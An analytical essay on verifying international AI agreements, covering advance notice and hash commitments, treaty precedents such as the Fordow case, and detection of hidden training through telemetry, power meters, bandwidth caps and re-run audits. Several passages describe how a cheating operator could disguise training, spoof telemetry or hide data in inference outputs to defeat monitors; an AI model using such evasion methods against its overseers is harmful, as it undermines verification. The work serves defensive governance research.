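The presumption also has loopholes. It does not apply to work within the limits, yet Barnett and Daley both note that reasoning models can gain abilities by running for longer, with no new training. A purpose test would in principle cover this, just as the general-purpose criterion covered the Novichoks before they were listed. But the other states would have to show what the developer was trying to do, as they would under Article I.

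*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues for judging AI by purpose. It argues that a model becomes a weapon through the way people develop, modify or deploy it, so governments should regulate intended use and foreseeable effects instead of hardware. Limits on compute, according to the paper, would burden harmless work and miss systems that are weapons.

The choice between the designs depends largely on when the harm occurs. If a model is dangerous only when someone misuses it, governments can wait and judge the use. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest managing behaviour instead of capabilities for technologies in the dead zone, and they accept that states could then respond only after the damage. Scher and colleagues fear a model that would leave nobody able to respond. A rule on activity is the better choice for that danger, even though it will catch some innocent projects.

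### What an inspector could establish

Much of the current technical work on verification concerns what AI hardware computes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to obtain raw evidence of what a cluster computed. It leaves others to decide which workloads to allow and to check whether declared workloads comply. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys two kinds of methods, neither of which determines a government's intentions: monitoring chips to catch prohibited workloads as they run, and auditing declared training runs afterwards to catch false declarations.

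With access to the code, data and records of the 10,000-chip cluster, an inspector could establish which model's parameters a job had updated, on what data and with how many FLOP, and compare these facts with the stated purpose. A model for reading X-rays, for example, should have been trained on X-rays. But the inspector could only infer, from contracts, staff and customers, what the state plans to do with the model next year.

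A purpose declaration is most useful when it is specific enough to imply facts about the activity. A declaration of "medical research" implies almost none. If a state declares that engineers fine-tuned a named model on 10 billion tokens of hospital records for a named hospital, it commits itself to a dataset, an amount of compute and a recipient, and an inspector could find any of these to be false.

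## Should a large training run be announced in advance or explained afterwards?

A specific declaration is also more useful if the state makes it before the run. If a government describes a fine-tuning job in advance, other governments can test that description against the power readings that follow. Once they have complained about the readings, the government knows what it has to explain and can tailor its description to fit.

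### What each duty proves

Suppose the state with 10,000 H100s gives notice on 1 March that it will use 1,000 of them to fine-tune a translation model, starting on 3 March and requiring 2 × 10²² FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the job should take about 14 hours. If those chips are still running it on 10 March, the notice was wrong, whatever the reason.

A state that explains a computing job afterwards can fit its account to what others have already observed. If it knows they saw 30 days of steady power use, it will describe work that takes 30 days, whether or not it is honest. A match between its account and the power readings is therefore very weak evidence that the account is true. Inspectors need evidence that the state had not seen when it wrote the account, or could not easily fake, such as customers' own records.

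Advance notice is less useful against a government that plans its deception. Such a government can announce a month of inference, train a model instead and make the power draw look like inference. But it has to choose its cover story before it knows what satellites or informants will detect. Notice also gives the other parties time to install instruments, or to object while they can still stop the run. If notice is compulsory, an unannounced run is itself a violation.

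States would still need to explain some things afterwards, because they cannot announce unplanned events, such as a sensor failing or a customer lying to a cloud provider. The MIRI draft agreement requires advance reports only for training runs above 10²² FLOP, not for inference or scientific simulations, which are among the most likely explanations for an anomaly.

### Committing to an account without showing it

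A government can get part of the benefit of advance notice while keeping the details secret. It can do this with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, a public procedure that turns any file into a string of 256 bits, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to make two files with the same hash.

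Before a run, the state's engineers would take three steps:

1. They put the training code, a list of the data files with a hash of each, and the FLOP estimate into one package, together with the cluster's identity and the start date.
2. They add a long random number, so that nobody can discover the contents by hashing likely guesses.
3. They hash the package and publish the result, or send it to the inspectorate, which records the date.

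If another government later questions the run, the state hands over the package and inspectors hash it themselves. A match shows that the package existed on the recorded date and has not changed since, so the state cannot have written it afterwards to fit the power readings.

The engineers can also hash each item separately, with its own random number, and then hash the list of results. This would let the state reveal the FLOP estimate and the data list but keep the code secret. Inspectors would hash the revealed items with their random numbers, combine the results with the hash of the code, and check that the hash of the full list matches the published string.

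A matching hash proves when the state wrote its account, but not that the account is true. The chips may have run different code, so inspectors would still have to test the package, for example by re-running part of the job. A state could also commit to many packages for the same month and later reveal whichever fits best. To prevent this, the rules would have to allow only one commitment for each group of chips and period, and let inspectors demand to see the package behind any commitment.

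A hash also gives no warning of a dangerous training run. Other governments learn that something is about to run, but not whether it is a weather forecast or a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. For dangerous training, they would want to see the hashed contents before the run starts.

### Forecasts and reports under the chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires declarations both in advance and afterwards. For Schedule 2 chemicals, it requires a forecast at least 60 days before each calendar year begins and a report within 90 days after it ends (Federation of American Scientists, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*). Both must give amounts and purposes, including the types of product, and the forecast must also include when the work will take place. For Schedule 1 facilities, the forecast is due 90 days ahead, according to an OPCW note (2020).

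For the ink company that uses 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, the government would have forecast its 2026 use by early November 2025, and must report the actual use by the end of March 2027. If the report gives 60 tonnes, or a different product, inspectors can see that it doesn't match the government's own forecast. The company can change its plans, for example to fill a large new order, but its government must declare any additional activity at least five days before it begins.

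This system is in routine use. The UK government (2025) gives companies guidance on declaring past work with Schedule 2 chemicals, and its *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) covers forecasts.

The deadlines would need to change for computing. Ten thousand H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.9 days, so a prohibited run could start and finish within a five-day notice period. An annual forecast might still be useful for a cluster's planned mix of work, but large training runs would need separate notices.

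### Large explosions under the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 deals with a problem much like that of the power readings, because a large mining blast can resemble a small nuclear test on a seismograph. Under the treaty text (CTBTO, 2023), states should give notice, in advance "if possible", of any single chemical explosion equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more, including its time, place, quantity and type of explosive, and intended purpose. A state may also invite others to visit the site.

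All of this is voluntary, and the treaty is not in force. Chalmers and Wingo (2024) explain in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that it needs ratification by all 44 states named in an annex. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A Canadian law would require notice from anyone who has already carried out a blast, but the Government of Canada lists that provision as not in force.

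The treaty's sensor network is already running. Chalmers and Wingo cite an estimate that a state would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of explosive to be 90% confident of evading the seismic stations. A 200-tonne mining blast could therefore attract attention even though it is too small for the notice rule.

For such cases, the treaty has a procedure for explaining events afterwards. Article IV, in the CTBTO's text, requires a state to answer a direct request for clarification within 48 hours. If the request goes through the Executive Council, a committee of 51 member states, the exchange may take 96 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the requesting state can ask for further clarification and then call a meeting of the council. If a state requests an on-site inspection, the suspected state has 72 hours to explain, and the inspection needs 30 votes in the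 council.

The treaty's technical staff would supply data but may not say whether a country has complied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*. Governments would judge the explanation themselves. Chalmers and Wingo warn that a formal request would be very public and that states could misuse the publicity. They think governments can build confidence more easily in private, and suggest starting with visits to test sites and voluntary declarations about them.

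A 48-hour limit would work well for compute if the state had already committed to a package by hash, because it would only have to retrieve the file. Without that commitment, two days might be too short for an honest government to collect records from a private data centre, while a dishonest one could have a false account ready.

### Modified Code 3.1 and the Fordow plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities worldwide, now requires states to declare new facilities much earlier than it once did. Its original rule, Code 3.1, asked for a plant's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA's board changed the rule in 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises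 construction.

Iran accepted the modified code in 2003 but announced in March 2007 that it would go back to the old one. On 21 September 2009, it told the IAEA that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant. This was Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the plant's existence. American officials said that their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for years and that Iran had written to the IAEA only because it had learned that the site had been discovered.

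Iran replied that it had declared the plant early, since no nuclear material had arrived and the old rule required notice only 180 days before any did. The IAEA held that Iran could not abandon the modified code without the agency's agreement. Iran also said it had chosen the site for enrichment in the second half of 2007, shortly after its announcement, as a backup in case of an attack on its main plant at Natanz. But the IAEA had satellite images of construction there from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Iran answered that the tunnels had begun as general emergency shelters.

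Iran's explanation that the plant was a backup for Natanz was hard to refute, because there had been real threats against Natanz. The plant's size was more suspicious. It was planned to hold about 3,000 centrifuges. If they were of the type then in use at Natanz, they would have needed decades to enrich a year's fuel for one large power reactor, but only about two years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Iran also changed its account of what the plant was for. In 2009 it declared enrichment to 5%, in 2010 it added research, and in 2011 it switched to 20%. If Iran had declared the plant earlier, inspectors could have followed the work from the start, though this would not have settled what Iran intended.

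Iran applied the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021, although the IAEA still considered the code binding. American aircraft bombed Fordow in June 2025.

Two lessons carry over to AI. A deadline should be tied to an event that outsiders can date, such as the start of a computation, which is easier to date than a government's decision to build something. The duty should also be in the main agreement, so that a state cannot drop it without leaving the agreement.

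### Rules for AI training

Article IV(2) of the MIRI draft agreement requires approval as well as notice before any training run above 10²² FLOP. A state must first report all the code, all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP to the coalition's technical body. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The technical body's staff can examine the data under supervision, but inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. During the run, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the model, which would let it compare the actual training with the plan.

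Under the draft, a state that discovers an unreported run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run can resume only if the technical body approves. A good explanation might help win that approval, but it would not make the original run lawful.

The European Union's AI Act uses a much higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of when a model reaches this threshold or when it becomes known that it will. In the same notice, the company may argue that the model does not pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to the EU market or public. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument, but the company does not need permission to train.

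It is not obvious when a company "knows" that a model will cross the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends using the point when the developer commits resources to pretraining, a few days to two weeks before the run. Developers have some idea of the run's size 3 to 12 months ahead, but early estimates are very uncertain. The Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, note that large runs require the "upfront allocation of compute resources", so companies can usually foresee crossing the threshold.

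Even so, the notice may come too late to prevent the training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.9 days. An owner who learned the size of the run only a week before it started could finish it before the two-week deadline. This matters less for the EU, which aims to regulate models on the market, than it would for a treaty meant to stop the training itself.

The United States briefly had a reporting requirement too. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told companies to report planned or ongoing training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues note that it also covered clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order.

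| | MIRI draft agreement | EU AI Act | US Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| When notice is due | Before the run | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will | While planning or carrying out the run |
| Needs approval to start | Yes | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | Proposal | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 |

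### Secrecy, delay and too many notices

Companies and armed forces would object that advance notice reveals their plans. Hashes and the MIRI draft's rule that data can stay at the site reduce this problem but don't remove it. The number and timing of hashes would still show how busy a programme is, and inspectors from a rival power would read the training code under the draft. A compromise would be to accept hashes for inference and simulations and require full disclosure only for training above a threshold.

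Two weeks' notice would be a minor delay for the largest runs. Erben and colleagues put typical training time for a frontier model at two to six months, after months of planning. The delay would be a much bigger problem for a 10²² FLOP run, which 10,000 H100s can finish in 42 minutes. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, but Article IV sets no deadline for inspectors to approve or refuse a training run, so either country could stall the other's work by not answering. A time limit for decisions would reduce that risk. The draft does let the technical body give a presumption of approval to some safe activities, such as medical technology.

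Advance notice is harder when nobody knows at the start how large the research will be. Engineers often try many settings and continue from the ones that work. The draft counts a large search like this as a training run if it updates parameters. Erben and colleagues add that some developers may move to continuous training, in which a model keeps learning without a clear start or end. They suggest that notice should then be due when the developer commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set time.

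Developers could also announce a ceiling instead of a forecast, and file an amendment before exceeding it. The draft already allows the technical body to approve a set of small changes in advance. A cautious developer, however, will set its ceiling far above what it needs, and a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for a 10²² FLOP experiment predicts very little. Reports of actual use afterwards, as in the chemical treaty, would show which developers do this habitually.

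Finally, inspectors might receive more notices than they can read. Erben and colleagues' projections for the number of models above the EU threshold between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, and the MIRI threshold is a thousand times lower. A state could also send hundreds of trivial notices to hide an important one. Under the chemical treaty, inspectors visit only some of the plants that states declare. Under an AI agreement, software could check every notice against the cluster's capacity, and inspectors could likewise visit only the largest runs and a random sample of the rest.

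## Can a state show that its chips were running a model and not training one?

Inference is the most ordinary explanation for the 10,000-chip cluster's month of steady power, and the MIRI draft agreement does not require a state to announce inference beforehand. A state that offers this explanation would have to support it with records of what the chips did. Training and inference run on the same chips, but instruments can measure differences between them.

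### What training adds

Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and an update to the parameters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update is the easiest part to recognise. It probably consists mostly of moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power use drops briefly.

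Training also needs more memory. The chip must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, and the usual training methods store several extra numbers for each parameter. A common setup takes about 16 bytes per parameter, not counting the intermediate results, while inference with 16-bit numbers takes 2. But a full memory does not prove that a chip was training a model, because a busy inference server also stores data on every open conversation.

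Training differs most from running a model in how much the copies of the model communicate. In a big training run, many copies process different data, and after each step they have to combine their corrections to the parameters, called gradients. Copies that serve customers don't need to exchange anything with each other.

### Recognising training from telemetry

Telemetry consists of routine measurements that chips report about themselves, such as power draw and temperature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether software could recognise training from these measurements alone. Rahman works at MIRI, which also published the draft agreement.

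They made 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia GPU (the most common type of AI chip), from a laptop GPU to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They read nine signals once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing each way between the GPU and its host computer.

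A snapshot of a chip's workload is not enough to tell running a model from training one. In a separate test of 286 setups that were not training, 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. Reading a long prompt is especially similar to training because the chip processes many tokens at once. Rahman and Tajdari therefore looked at how the readings changed over time. They split the readings into 30-second windows and built a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees.

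On held-out test runs, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. On 10,000 chips that ran only inference, that error rate would flag about 300 chips at any moment, so one flagged chip would be weak evidence of training.

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised 421 of the training runs. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. In the last round, the evader knew how the previous classifier worked. When they left one of that round's disguises out of the new classifier's examples, the classifier detected only 43% to 87% of the training. That range is a better guide than 98.2% to how well the method would work against a government that studies the classifier and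 invents a new disguise.

A prohibited run would last for many windows, which gives inspectors many chances to catch it, but a disguise that works in one window may well work in the next. The classifier did better on disguised training that used more than one GPU, catching at least 99.6% of it, even with disguises the classifier had not been trained on.

Every experiment used at most eight GPUs in a single server, so the results may not carry over to a cluster of thousands. None tested inference for many users at once, which a state with a large inference cluster would probably claim to be doing.

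Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can tamper with the telemetry, which is a more basic problem. A state that owns the chips also controls the software that reports the telemetry, so it could train a model while sending inspectors readings recorded during genuine inference. Preventing this would take tamper-resistant hardware, which is not yet available. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues look for signals that would remain usable even if inspectors trusted neither the chip nor its host computer.

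### Measuring power from outside

Inspectors could instead bring their own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They also tested it on training disguised in four ways that were new to it, and it caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule that looked for the drop in power during weight updates raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

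Another approach is to teach the software to recognize only one kind of work. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a test based only on the power readings of a GPU training Llama language models. The readings had a distinctive pattern over time. Training Qwen, another family of language models, produced readings close to this pattern, while inference and training an image classifier produced readings further from it. Readings for BERT, an older language model, were near the boundary. This experiment also used a single GPU.

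To check a state's claim that its chips were running inference, inspectors need the reverse test, comparing the chips' activity with known inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that classifying work by power use would be difficult against a determined government, but more feasible if inspectors could first record known work on the state's own chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with a small model. The software learned only from recordings of permitted work and flagged anything that did not resemble them. It flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within seconds.

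The alarm went off falsely only once in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. The remaining time is too short to show how often real inference would set it off. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI work kept the alarm on almost continuously, so a scientist's simulation would look as suspicious as a training run.

The method depends on having recordings of permitted work that contain no training. When Kimpson added training to these recordings, the software began to miss hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made, and later run some training themselves to check that the software still detects it.

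A meter for the whole site would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In most large training runs, all the chips compute and then exchange gradients at the same time, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. The steady power at the 10,000-chip cluster does not rule out this rhythm, because hourly averages would hide it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, calculated that a meter that takes at least two readings a second would detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the best disguise they found, 13% of runs escaped detection for a day, but in small experiments that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for training.

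These detection rates come from simulated power data. Large batches of inference can also produce a regular rhythm. The method does not cover training in which the chips are not synchronized.

### Capping the traffic between servers

Inspectors could use the difference in communication to block large training runs as well as detect them. They could limit how much data passes between groups of chips, so that each group can still serve customers but the groups cannot efficiently train a model together.

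*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the bandwidth needed for training and inference with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.3 terabytes as 16-bit numbers, and each server would have to send and receive that much at every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is more than 250 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. For inference, a group of 72 chips producing 10,000 tokens per second each would need only 1.4 megabytes per second, at two bytes per token.

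They also measured the traffic between two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Traffic averaged about 1 gigabyte per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second during inference. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would have allowed all the text, image and video generation they tried, although image generation peaked at 0.7 megabytes per second. A training method that communicates less often reduced total traffic about a hundredfold, but its occasional exchanges still went far over the cap.

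Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the cap, so inspectors would have to allow exceptions. In the prototype, the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". A real agreement would need equipment that the state could not alter.

A cap also does not prevent training inside a group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, above which the MIRI draft bans training runs, but only 23 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, its limit on further training of an existing model. Caps are therefore much better at preventing large pretraining runs than fine-tuning.

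### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning weakens all of these tests, because the model's attempts at its tasks are inference and can make up most of the work. Generating a token takes a third as much computation as training on it, but usually runs at a lower share of the chips' peak speed. If generation runs at 10% of peak speed, training runs at 40%, and the developer trains on only a tenth of the generated text, generation would take up 93% of the chips' time. On the 10,000-chip cluster, about 9,300 chips would be generating attempts and 700 would be updating the model. An inspector who checked ten chips at random would see only inference about half the time. Yet in a month the 700 chips could do 7 × 10²³ FLOP of training, seven times the draft's limit for an existing model.

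The chips that do the updates could also be in another building or country. A power meter at the first site would then record only inference, so inspectors would have to find out where the outputs went.

How often chips receive new copies of a model may help distinguish reinforcement learning from a commercial service. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate outputs need fresh copies as training proceeds, while a commercial service changes models much less often. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, so sending one copy under a cap of 1 megabyte per second would take more than two days and slow ordinary reinforcement learning considerably. But some methods change only a small share of the parameters and would have much less to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether caps would stop either kind of training, and Rahman and Tajdari do not list reinforcement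 learning among their types of training run.

### An inference ledger for 10,000 chips

Suppose the state now hands over an inference ledger, a record of every request and the number of tokens processed. Its model has 100 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token), so a token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The ledger lists 10 trillion tokens for the month:

10¹³ tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

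The cluster's peak capacity for the month was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the ledger accounts for about 8% of it. The remainder is about 24 times the draft's threshold for banning training runs. But this gap alone does not disprove the ledger, because memory speed often limits how fast chips can generate tokens.

To generate a token, the chips have to read all 200 gigabytes of active parameters from memory. If eight H100s share the model and each reads 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes 7.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.025 milliseconds at peak speed, so with a single user the chips would use less than 1% of their arithmetic capacity. Inference software raises this share by handling several requests together, so that the chips read the parameters once for all of them. With 23 requests at a time, the eight chips would reach 8% of peak speed, and 1,250 groups of eight chips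 would generate 10 trillion tokens in 30 days.

So the ledger is consistent with every chip generating text. But if the software handled 59 requests at a time, the chips would reach 20% of their peak, and 3,900 of them could have generated all the tokens. At 40% utilisation, the other 6,100 could have done about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, six times the ban's limit. The table shows which records would distinguish the two cases.

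| Record | All 10,000 chips generating text | 3,900 generating text, 6,100 training |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled at once by eight chips | About 23 in every group | About 59 in some groups, none in others |
| Traffic between groups of chips | Low everywhere | Very high among the 6,100 |
| Site power, read at least twice a second | Usually no common rhythm | Rises and falls about once a second, unless disguised |
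| Customer traffic and billing | 10 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |

The ledger also has to fit the rest of the state's account. The state might claim that the cluster was working through a backlog. In that case, nobody was waiting for a quick answer, and the operator could have handled far more than 23 requests at a time. Inspectors should ask why it did not, and what share of the tokens were in prompts. Kimpson notes that arithmetic speed limits how fast a model reads prompts, while memory speed limits how fast it generates text. If nine-tenths of the tokens were in prompts, slow memory would not explain the gap.

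The state would do better to account for the chips' time rather than their FLOP. In what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", the operator records what each chip was doing, inspectors verify the records, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. The 10,000 chips had 7.2 million chip-hours in the month. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, so the state would have to account for more than 90% of the time to rule one out. To rule out 10²³ FLOP of further training, it would have to account for 99%.

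Hidden training could run alongside the declared work even if every chip-hour were recorded, because a chip has spare arithmetic capacity while it waits for its memory. Total electricity use would not reliably reveal this. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much the energy used per operation varies on A100 GPUs. They showed that an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41% of a chip's capacity without using more energy than honest work might. Their upper limit was 116%, which exceeds 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work.

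The limit fell to 5.9% if inspectors could also re-run the declared work and observe the chips' clock speed, and if they made some further assumptions about the hidden work. On the 10,000 H100s, that share would still be 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the ban allows. Inspectors would therefore need power traces that show changes from moment to moment. Kimpson's test with the current probe used such traces, and the software detected training that shared a chip with inference.

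Customer traffic and billing records would show whether the 10 trillion tokens were real and who received them. At two bytes per token, they come to only 20 terabytes, so keeping a full record would be easy. A network tap, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, could record fingerprints of everything that entered and left the site. Re-running logged prompts, as in *DiFR* (2025), could check that the declared model produced the answers. At $1 per million tokens, customers would have paid $10 million, and foreign customers could confirm their share from their own accounts. If customers can confirm only 2 trillion tokens, the state still has to explain who used the other 8 trillion. They might have gone to its own ministries or been attempts in a reinforcement learning run.

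## How could inspectors check a state's records of what its chips did?

Customers can confirm only the part of an inference ledger that concerns them, so inspectors would have to check the rest by testing the state's own records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes between checking accuracy, which is whether the chips did the work the state describes, and checking completeness, which is whether they also did something large that the state left out.

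Accurate records can be incomplete. In one version of the ledger example, 3,900 chips generated all 10 trillion tokens while the other 6,100 trained a model. Every entry in that ledger is true, so inspectors could check all of it, find no error and still miss the training run. A state could also account for every chip-hour with invented jobs, so inspectors need to check both accuracy and completeness. Baker and colleagues expect a cheating state to look for the weakest check, so an agreement is only about as strong as that check.

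Inspectors would have two other tasks: deciding whether accurately declared work obeys the rules, and finding clusters that the state never declared.

### Re-running a sample

To test accuracy, inspectors can repeat part of the declared work. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as "proof of learning", and Yonadav Shavit applied it in 2023 to rules on large training runs. The procedure has five steps:

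1. **Log.** The state's software saves everything that someone would need to repeat the work. For training, this means the code, the data, the random seeds (numbers that determine the software's "random" choices) and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. For inference, it means the prompts, answers, seeds and model version.
2. **Commit.** The state sends inspectors hashes of the records as the work proceeds, so that it cannot rewrite them later.
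3. **Sample.** Only then do inspectors choose, at random, which records to test. A state that knew the choice in advance could keep honest records for those jobs alone.
4. **Re-run.** On machines that both sides trust, software loads a checkpoint, repeats the training steps that followed it and produces its own version of the next checkpoint. For inference, it gives the model a logged prompt with the logged seed.
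5. **Compare.** The software compares its result with the logged one and accepts small differences.

A match shows that this model gives these answers to these prompts, but not which chips produced them, since the state could have used another cluster.

### How many samples are enough?

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the records is false and that re-running a false record always exposes it. One random sample misses the false records with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* samples all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

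1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The total number of records has almost no effect on these chances. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the state's ledger would list 10 billion answers, but eight H100s working at the ledger's average speed could regenerate a sample of 3,200 in about 17 minutes.

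Inspectors should sample chip-hours at random, not ledger entries, because a state could put all its false reporting in one huge entry among millions of small ones. If false entries covered a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the month's chip-hours, inspectors would need about 30 samples for a 95% chance of drawing at least one chip-hour from it. For 10²³ FLOP of further training, about a hundredth of the month's chip-hours, they would need about 300.

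Training takes more resources to check. Suppose the state divides a fine-tuning run into 1,000 segments. Re-running 300 of them repeats 30% of the work. If the state divides the run into 10,000 segments instead, re-running 300 repeats only 3%, but the state has to store 10,000 checkpoints, at about a terabyte each for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The formula also overestimates the chance of detection if a re-run can miss a false record. If re-runs expose only half of the false records they check, 300 samples have a 78% chance of catching a lie that affects 1% of records, instead of 95%. Some lies affect very few records. A state could join segments from two different training runs and present them as one run, so that only the segment at the join is false. With 10,000 segments, 300 samples would find that segment just 3% of the time. For this case, Baker and colleagues recommend running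 tests that take little compute on every segment, such as checking whether the parameters change abruptly.

### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, because each sum is rounded back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. A GPU splits its sums among many parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time. When a model generates text, a tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores it picks, and everything after that point may differ. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) collected 1,000 answers from OpenAI's 4o-mini to the same prompt with the same seed. The answers still diverged, though only at certain tokens.

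Under controlled conditions, rerunning a computation can give exactly the same result. In tests for *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 inference runs matched exactly across two separate H100 servers. Results from an H100 and an older A100 differed slightly, so inspectors would want the same type of chip as the state used. This is a risk if the chip comes from the state's own factories, because it might contain hidden circuits that fake a match. Imitating the chip in software would avoid this risk, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the computing overhead at around 10,000 times.

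Inspectors can instead accept differences and measure them. With *DiFR*, software predicts each token using the same random seed as the original run and measures how far the logged tokens depart from its predictions. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly when an operator had substituted a compressed version of the model.

Any tolerance also lets a cheat hide some information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates the amount at about 0.1 bits per token. Over the ledger's 10 trillion tokens, a state that controlled every answer could smuggle out about 125 gigabytes, enough to store a model with 60 billion parameters.

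### Records that match but are false

A state might submit "training" code that reads finished parameters hidden in the data and copies them into the model. Inspectors who reran that code would get the logged result every time. Baker and colleagues describe defences that Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023. The model must start from verifiably random values and see its data in a verifiably random order, and inspectors check that each checkpoint has memorised the most recent data. Experiments on these defences have been limited. A random order is also impossible in reinforcement learning when the model generates its data as it trains.

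The state could instead describe real work but exaggerate how much computing it took. It might list the same job twice, or submit code with extra steps that the chips never ran. Each re-run would match the state's records, and the state could use the surplus chip-hours for a hidden job.

### Network taps

Inspectors can check whether the records are complete by comparing the declared chip-hours with the hours available and with telemetry, but padded entries would distort the comparison. Network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, would provide separate evidence. In the ledger example, taps between servers could pick up the gradients that the 6,100 chips exchanged.

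Taps between individual chips would show the most. But those links carry terabytes per second and use proprietary designs, so manufacturers would have to modify them. Links between servers are slower and more open, though even there a tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. The taps would have to record a random sample of the traffic, or keep only hashes and leave the data with the state. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how to establish from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code.

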